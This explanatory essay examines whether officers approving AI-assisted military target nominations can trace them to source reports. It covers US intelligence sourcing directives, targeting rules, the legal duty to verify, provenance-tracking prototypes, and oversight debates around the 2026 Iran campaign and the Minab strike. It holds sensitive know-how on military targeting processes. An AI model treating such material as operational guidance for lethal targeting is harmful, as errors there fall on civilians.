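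Removing one report at a time can still miss the most important dependence. If the informant's report and the intercepted call would each be enough to produce "weapons in the building", removing either one changes nothing. By the test's definition, neither report was influential, and a model's statement that it relied on neither would be correct. Testing every pair as well would take another 190 runs, or 760 with repeats, so testing only the pairs suspected of sharing an origin would take fewer runs.

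## What sourcing and verification rules require of a nomination

American intelligence analysts already have to write down much of what a score or a bare citation leaves out. Their rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 covers how to cite sources. National Intelligence University traces the analytic standards to a law Congress passed in 2004 after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons.

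### What analysts must write down

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the text of Directive 206, provides four ways to describe sources.

| Element | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the report's originator, identifier, title and date of issue | Yes, whenever the text cites a source or a judgement depends on one |
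| Source descriptor | A short account of factors such as the source's access, motives, possible bias and age | Yes, in the text or the endnote |
| Source summary statement | The strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which matter most, and which corroborate or conflict with one another | No, but "strongly encouraged" |
| Appended reference citation | Background material that did not affect the judgement | No |

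The endnotes record lineage, while influence and corroboration belong in the summary statement, which is optional.

The date in an endnote is the date the source report was issued. If the information itself dates from a significantly different time, the source descriptor is supposed to include that date too. Descriptors have to come from the original report, and an analyst who substantially changes one must flag and explain the change. But agencies can shorten or remove sourcing in copies for readers with lower clearances, so an allied officer may receive the same conclusion with less of the sourcing behind it.

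Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate reported information from assumptions and judgements. In the weapons-store example, "the informant reported weapons" is information, "the building holds weapons" is a judgement, and "the caller does not know the informant" is an assumption. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also discuss plausible alternatives and acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusion.

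The directive defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20–45%, "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. If the three inputs in the example are independent, the building very likely holds weapons (86%). If the caller was repeating the informant, weapons are only likely (61%), and if the informant's tip also affected the reading of the image, they are unlikely (39%).

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and analysts must not put the two in the same sentence. But according to National Intelligence University, the directive did not define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently. Two agencies could both report "moderate confidence" and mean different things.

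### Whether the directives cover nominations and scores

Directive 203 applies to every analytic product of the intelligence agencies. Directive 206 applies only to products that an intelligence agency develops to convey analytic assessments, based mostly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. The agency must also have designated that type of product for a central list. It is not publicly known whether the list includes target nominations.

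There is a good case that only the intelligence reports behind a nomination need full sourcing, not the nomination itself. A nomination often comes from a component command or a task force, and it is a request for permission to attack, which makes it an operational proposal.

Directive 206 arguably covers nominations because most of a target folder is analysis, and ODNI defines analytic products broadly enough to include compilations, databases and graphics. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires "all analytic products" to follow the directive. The directive makes an exception for urgent work, and its examples include time-sensitive and unit-level military operations, so it evidently covers some products that support operations.

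The narrow reading fits the scope clause better, because the directive covers only what an agency designates. The choice of reading matters less for American target folders, because a 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction separately required their sourcing to follow Directive 206.

The exceptions to the sourcing rules may also apply to nominations. When full sourcing isn't feasible in time, an agency can send out a product without it and reissue the complete version within 30 days. If commanders had relied on this exception in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, they could have struck about 10,000 targets before the sourcing for the first day's targets was due.

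A model's score is harder to classify. If it appears automatically on a screen inside the command that ran the model, it is probably not a product, because no agency has reviewed it and sent it to outside readers. But it fits the directive's definition of a source, which includes data records and databases, so an analyst who relies on it has to cite and describe it. If an agency's analysts review a model's ranked list and send it to a command, the list looks much more like a product, though the agency would still have to designate it as one.

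The sensible way to source a model's score is to describe the model as a method and cite the reports that supplied its features. This satisfies both ODNI's sourcing directive and its requirement that analysts identify their methods as well as their sources. Citations should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. When a score combines hundreds of features, an analyst could argue that the score itself is that source and cite only "Model 7, 0.86", without the reports. But sourcing is meant to let readers judge the quality and scope of the underlying sources, and they can't do that from the score alone.

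### What the targeting rules add, and what commanders can skip

The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further than ODNI in requiring staff to put drone video, tactical reports and other material without a serial number into the target folder, so that the folder holds all the intelligence used to develop the target. A classifier's detection seems to belong there too, although their instruction predates Maven.

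The instruction's templates include much less detail than this rule requires. The sample sourcing entry consists of a report's serial number, originator and date, with no descriptor. Each text entry in the database also begins with a "date of last information", which the instruction defines as the date when someone created or revised the entry. A minor edit could therefore make an old observation look new, as with the "updated" field in the invented depot's record.

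If an analyst doesn't select a confidence level, the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged", which is also what a 6 means in the Admiralty code. A later reader can't tell whether the analyst considered the question or skipped the field.

The table lists the main checks in the 2016 instruction.

| Check | Must it happen? | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing under Directive 206 | Yes, before vetting | Not for units, personnel and equipment that are clearly military |
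| Separate quality check by the command | Yes | The command sets up its own process |
| Target vetting by the intelligence agencies | No | The instruction advises against skipping it |
| Legal advice and validation | Yes | Commands can adapt the process |
| Removal of a target whose intelligence has passed the cut-off date | Yes | Each command sets its own cut-off |
| Revalidation of target graphics | Every five years, or as soon as possible before operations in a crisis | Other rules can require it sooner |

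The instruction acknowledges that in a crisis, forces may attack targets that have not been vetted or developed to its standards.

The cut-off date is potentially the strongest protection against old labels. Once it passes, staff must tell the validation authority that the target's validity has expired, and the target should go through vetting and validation again before it returns to a list. But a command can choose a ten-year cut-off and comply as fully as if it had chosen six months. Before the cut-off, a target should return to vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does, so an unnoticed change would not trigger a new review. Reports that the imagery for Minab was seven years old suggest that staff either missed the five-year deadline or revalidated the site without a newer picture.

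A commander can approve a strike even if an agency vetting the target disagrees with its description. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) states that the agencies' responses don't limit a commander's authority to attack, and that they exist to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in" it. The Joint Chiefs have since issued newer versions of both documents, so some of these details may have changed.

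### The legal duty to verify a target

Two provisions of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bear directly on the evidence for a nomination. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not serving a military purpose.

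The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds countries that never joined the protocol. The presumption has been more disputed. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual originally said that customary law did not include it, but a 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military targets.

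The essay and the American position still differ on honest mistakes. In the essay's account of the law, an attack on a school violates the rule against attacking civilian objects even if the attacker sincerely believed it was a barracks. The American position is that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the rule, since commanders can act only on the information they have. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target would be a separate violation under Article 57, whatever the attacker believed.

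What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that the standard requires, at a minimum, reasonably current information about the target. This seems right for fixed sites but less so for a truck that will leave in ten minutes. Because feasibility depends on resources, better software can increase what the law requires. If staff can open the original report behind a nomination in a minute, it is harder to argue that reading it wasn't feasible.

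An officer can apply the presumption of civilian use only if the doubt is visible, and fusion can hide that doubt. At the disputed building, for example, a score of 86% would hide the classifier's detection of a bakery. Neither article sets a probability above which doubt disappears. Even if the 86% is perfectly calibrated, 14 of every 100 buildings with that score hold no weapons.

Poor verification rarely leads to a war crimes conviction, because the most relevant offence under the International Criminal Court's statute requires an intentional attack on civilian objects. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. It requires that the accused knew or should have known of a duty and negligently failed to perform it. A written rule to check the date of information would make such a duty easier to prove. Prosecutors would also need a record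 of who was supposed to check it, which lineage can provide.

### Rules for military AI in late 2026

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including one that its systems should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit. Such an audit would help an investigator find out that a model learned from unconfirmed labels. But the principle applies to the system as a whole, so engineers could document every dataset and test without giving an officer any way to trace one score to the informant behind it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon still applies the principle in its 2020 form.

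Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, has more detailed requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the military must test the hardware and software of covered weapons, train operators to understand the limits of the weapons' autonomy, and give operators a "readily understandable" interface. These rules deal with how a weapon behaves, and an interface can be understandable without showing the reports behind a target's label.

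Also, the directive probably does not cover software that only drafts or ranks nominations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the whole software chain behind an attack as a weapon system would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum's aim is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth with concerns that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

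Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate's military committee approved provisions in June that emphasise human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The provisions do not become law through committee approval alone.

One of the intelligence agencies' rules, a standard attached to Directive 206, deals with AI more directly. Pangea Research describes it as guidance on citing public and commercial information, including how analysts should document their use of AI tools. An analyst who used a language model to search Iranian business listings would presumably have to record that. But because the guidance was written for open sources, it may not apply to a model that scores secret intercepts and informants' reports.

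### A source statement for the weapons store

The table shows how a statement for the weapons-store example could follow both directives. The report numbers, dates and some details are invented, and classification markings are left out. The analyst has concluded that the caller was probably repeating the informant's story.

| Part | Text | Could a learned score supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | It is likely that the building holds weapons. | Yes, if the score is calibrated and allows for the repeated story |
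| Confidence | Confidence in this judgement is low, because no source reports having seen the weapons. | **No** |
| Informant | Report H-114, issued 10 March. The informant cleans the building every week and was last there on 3 March, but has never entered the locked room. The owner owes the informant wages. | **No** |
| Intercepted call | Report S-207, issued 12 March, about a call on 11 March. The caller is unidentified and used a word that can also mean "tools". | **No** |
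| Image | Image G-051, taken and issued on 14 March because of the informant's report. In tests, the classifier detected suspicious activity at 50% of weapons stores and 10% of ordinary buildings. | **No**, though the model's test records could supply the percentages |
| Assumptions | The caller was repeating the informant, and the tip did not affect the reading of the image. If the caller had separate knowledge, weapons are very likely. If the tip did affect the reading, they are unlikely. | **No**, though rerunning a model could show the effect of each assumption |
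| Alternatives | The activity could be ordinary deliveries, or the weapons could be next door. | **No** |
| Source summary | The informant and the caller count as one source. The judgement depends on both their story and the image, and without either one, weapons would be unlikely. | **No**, though reruns could help show which inputs matter |
| Earlier judgements | This is the first assessment of the building, and it does not rely on any earlier target list. | **No** |

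Software around the model could fill in more of the table. It could attach report numbers and dates if somebody had logged them, and a language model could copy the informant's dispute with the owner from the officer's remarks. But someone would first have to meet the informant and write those remarks. The software also couldn't determine from the existing features whether the caller knows the informant.

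Writing such a statement for every target would perhaps take less time than critics of paperwork expect. If each statement took 30 minutes, the Iran campaign's 340 targets a day would require 170 hours of work, or about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. This estimate covers only the time to write down what the analysts already know. Finding out whether the caller and the informant have ever spoken could take days.

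## How far an approving officer can trace a nomination

An approving officer who receives a nomination without a source statement has to work backwards from its conclusion towards the raw reporting. In the weapons-store example, the officer starts with "this building probably holds weapons" or "86%". A complete trail leads back to an informant who cleans the building, a recorded phone call and a photograph.

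The officer needs to know which reports went into the nomination, which would change the result if withdrawn, which are independent, and how old each one is. The table shows how far back the officer can usually trace a nomination.

| Question | Analyst's paragraph | Explicit formula | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reports went in? | The reports the analyst cited | The report behind each ratio, if someone recorded it | The report behind each feature, if the system stored the link |
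| Which would change the result? | The analyst's own recollection | An exact recalculation | A rerun, which may be unreliable if no training case lacked that source |
| Which are independent? | What the collecting agencies know and will disclose | The same | The same |
| How old is each? | The date of information, if the analyst kept it | The linked report, though the ratio may not allow for age | The linked report, though age may not be a feature |

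### Which reports went in

With an analyst's paragraph, the officer can follow a citation to a report and, with the right clearance, to the transcript or photograph behind it. The officer can't trace anything the analyst read but didn't cite. With a formula, the officer can trace the intercept's ratio of 6 to the call, but the ratio also depends on somebody's judgement about how often such calls turn up, and that judgement may not be written down.

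With a trained model, an approving officer can trace a feature such as "human report present" to the informant's report. The officer can also trace the weight on that feature to thousands of past cases, but in practice no further, because no single case set the weight.

Information can also disappear between the original report and the officer's copy. Sentinel Colorado reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to secret within seconds. This let them share it with drone operators, who presumably got useful information sooner. But a less classified version usually omits the details that could show whether two reports came from one person. It is not publicly known whether the bots keep a link to the original,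 and an operator cleared only for secret material couldn't open it anyway.

Copying errors can also prevent an approving officer from tracing a nomination to its sources. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that AI models occasionally "flip a digit around". One wrong digit in a report number can send the officer to an unrelated report.

Sometimes the military cannot establish whether a model was involved. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars and The Independent investigated the case in 2026, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is right, the lineage of those strikes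 is missing a processing step, and nobody can test what that step contributed. The records may still exist in a form that the press office couldn't search, and an investigator with access might be able to find out.

The public can wait years to learn of software's role in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres from the raid when Project Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men and blew off the third man's right arm. The software's role became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

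Tracing a nomination back to the software would justify only part of it. A vehicle detection supports the claim that a vehicle is there, but not that the people inside are a threat. Somebody added the second claim, and its basis has to be elsewhere in the record.

### Withdrawing a source

Friedman and colleagues built an Air Force-funded prototype that shows what depends on a given source. It is based partly on an older idea, the provenance graph, which records entities (such as documents and claims), activities (such as translating or inferring) and the people or software that carried them out. Links in the graph connect each claim to whatever produced it.

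The other is truth maintenance, a form of assumption-based reasoning that stores each claim with its justification. A step's output fails if any of its inputs fails, but a claim with several separate derivations needs only one of them. The software uses these rules to work out the claim's environments. Each environment is a set of sources and steps that is enough to support the claim. When a user withdraws a source, every environment containing it fails, but the claim stands as long as one environment remains.

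Suppose the staff in the weapons-store example nominate any building with a score above 50%. The three inputs, treated as independent, give these scores:

| Inputs kept | Score | Enough for a nomination? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | 17–24% | No |
| Informant and image | 51% | Yes |
| Informant and call | 56% | Yes |
| Call and image | 61% | Yes |
| All three | 86% | Yes |

Each pair of the three inputs is a minimal environment for the nomination, meaning that the two inputs together are enough to support it but neither is enough alone. The nomination therefore still holds if any one input is lost, but fails if any two are.

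Friedman and colleagues also let people attach a confidence level to any item. In their fictional example about a cargo ship's location, a reviewer gives a news document a confidence of 0.1, and the low figure spreads to the claims derived from it. When the reviewer withdraws the document, the ship's location still has other support. The user chooses whether a claim with several derivations takes the lowest, highest or average confidence, so derivations at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 could produce any of those three numbers. None of these rules adds confidence for independent agreement, although the paper suggests that a Bayesian method could.

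The prototype represents each program, including a trained model, as a single step. A user can withdraw the whole program and see what fails, but can't see how much each input affected its output. To find that out, an engineer has to rerun the model with an input missing.

When an analyst writes a paragraph, software can apply only the dependencies on sources that the analyst recorded, for example by noting that the conclusion needs both the informant's report and the image.

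### Why removing one source at a time is not enough

Suppose a report from an excellent informant has a likelihood ratio of 40 and enters the file twice under different numbers. One formula counts the two copies once, while another treats them as independent reports.

| | Both copies kept | One withdrawn | Both withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the copies once | 68% | 68% | 5% |
| Counts the copies twice | 99% | 68% | 5% |

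In the first row, a test that removes one report at a time gives both copies an influence of zero, although the nomination rests entirely on them. The test is less misleading with the second formula, where it shows a drop of 31 points, even though the first formula is better.

The ship example has the same problem, even though no report was copied. The transponder and the name-recognition software could each seem unnecessary, but the claim fails if both are removed.

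A better test is to find the smallest group of sources whose removal defeats every environment. For the copied report, that group is two documents but only one person, and an officer worried about a liar needs the count of people. Friedman and colleagues make such tests easier by letting users withdraw a whole category of source or type of processing at once, but this works only if someone has recorded which items belong together.

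### Which reports are independent

A provenance graph can show that reports share an origin only if somebody recorded the connection. If it shows no shared origin, either the reports are independent or nobody recorded the connection.

In the weapons-store example, suppose the caller was repeating the informant's story but the graph has no link between them. An officer who withdraws the informant sees a score of 61%, and the nomination stands. If the graph had the link, withdrawing the informant would also remove the call, leaving only the image and a score of 21%, far below the threshold.

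The graph also needs to distinguish kinds of dependence. The informant's tip determined where to point the camera, but not what it recorded there. If the graph treats the photograph as derived from the tip, withdrawing the informant deletes both the tip and the photograph, and the score wrongly falls to 5%.

A tip is harder to withdraw if it affected how someone interpreted other evidence. If the Kabul record contained only "loaded explosives", software could keep or delete that entry but couldn't restore a more cautious description, so somebody would have to watch the video again to write one.

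The officer can ask the collecting agencies whether two reports came from the same person, and the agencies could answer yes or no without disclosing a name. Even if the answer is no, one source may have heard the story from the other. The officer may be unable to trace the reports further because nobody can safely question the sources again.

### How old each report is

An officer can apply the same withdrawal test to dates by removing every observation older than a chosen limit and checking whether the rest still support the conclusion. In the invented example of the ammunition depot, a five-year limit removes the 2012 photograph of crates, and none of the remaining observations support the label.

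If a conclusion has several environments, its age can be calculated as follows:

age of conclusion = the smallest value, across all environments, of the age of the oldest item in that environment

In February 2026, the conclusion about the depot has only one environment (a set of evidence that supports it). That environment includes the 2012 photograph, so the conclusion is almost 14 years old. If a reliable informant had seen ammunition inside in February 2025, the conclusion would have a second environment and would be only one year old.

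This calculation requires a date of information for each observation. An officer who finds only a date of issue or an "updated" field still has to trace the record back to the observation. At Minab, the test could have shown that the school's military label was old if the database had linked the label to the observation behind it. CNN's sources said commanders there overrode a simpler warning about old intelligence.

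### Whether source information improves a reviewer's judgement

Officers who can open the reports would plausibly reject more bad nominations, but the evidence for this is thin. Friedman and colleagues had not yet tested their prototype on users and called a user study an important next step.

The closest experiments mostly tested explanations of a model's output, and most were non-military, with clinicians, students or members of the public as participants. In one, people recovered from fewer of the model's errors when they saw written explanations than when they saw predicted probabilities. This is a reason to doubt that more text always helps, but it doesn't show what would happen if reviewers could open the original evidence. The Army captains in Samet's study received source grades, but they had no machine recommendation to judge, and their answers couldn't be checked against a true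 outcome.

A direct test could use invented nominations, some with a planted fault such as a copied source or an old observation. Half the reviewers would see only the conclusion and score, while the other half could also open the reports. Because the researchers wrote the cases, they would know which nominations should be rejected.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score the test, so the researchers would need to report mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections separately. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong. A reviewer who approves all 100 is right 90% of the time. Another reviewer who rejects six of the wrong ones and nine good ones is right only 87% of the time, but has prevented six mistaken strikes.

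### The dispute over human verification

American officials have repeatedly said people remain in control. Early in the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to Breaking Defense (2026), Admiral Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, promised there would always be "a human in the loop" and argued that machines can't be held accountable.

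These statements specify who decides, but not what that person reads before deciding. An officer can make the final decision without opening any of the source reports.

NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that even senior lawmakers responsible for defence did not know how AI was being used. While asking about a type of attack drone at a Senate hearing early in the war, Senator Mark Kelly asked whether AI was assisting targeting decisions. According to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, published by Kelly's office, Major General Steven Marks offered a classified briefing instead and added that any system must comply with the law of armed conflict.

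The most direct public exchange took place in a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley had set out to explain how the Pentagon's AI office equips the forces. Representative Jacobs then asked him which policy ensures human responsibility when Maven flags potential targets, since the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive covers only individual weapon systems. According to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, Stanley replied that rules on lethal force predate AI and that commanders are responsible for applying them. Asked why AI in operational decisions has no directive of its own, he said the department views AI like any other technology.

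Stanley has a point about responsibility, because a commander still has legal duties when software prepares the file. But he named no policy that requires anyone to trace a recommendation to its sources. He also argued that people and AI both make mistakes alone and make better decisions together. That could be true if they make different mistakes, but an officer who sees only the model's conclusion has little basis for catching the model's errors.

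In September, witnesses similarly told Congress that human approval may not be enough because AI leaves less time to intervene, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists the five witnesses, who came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, with none representing the Pentagon. One of them, Steven Feldstein, had earlier told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that scale set AI targeting in the Iran war apart.

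Hehir (2026) warns in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that people could approve a partly invented intelligence assessment within seconds. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on autonomous weapons. Just Security raises the related problem of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

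The speed of the campaign alone doesn't show how far officers could trace nominations. Stanley said that what once took days now takes seconds, and Cooper made a similar claim, but both were describing how quickly software processes information, and neither said how long an officer spends on an approval. At about 340 targets a day, American forces struck one roughly every four minutes around the clock. One officer could hardly trace them all, but ten working in parallel would have about 40 minutes for each. Faster searches could also give officers more time to read the reports, unless commanders use all the saved time to strike more targets.

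The public evidence therefore better supports the officials' claim that people approve strikes than any claim that those people verify the underlying intelligence. Common Dreams reported that, after Minab, Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. An official could truthfully answer yes to the second question if someone had checked the coordinates against the database. That check would have confirmed that the missile was aimed at the listed site, even though the listing was years out of date.
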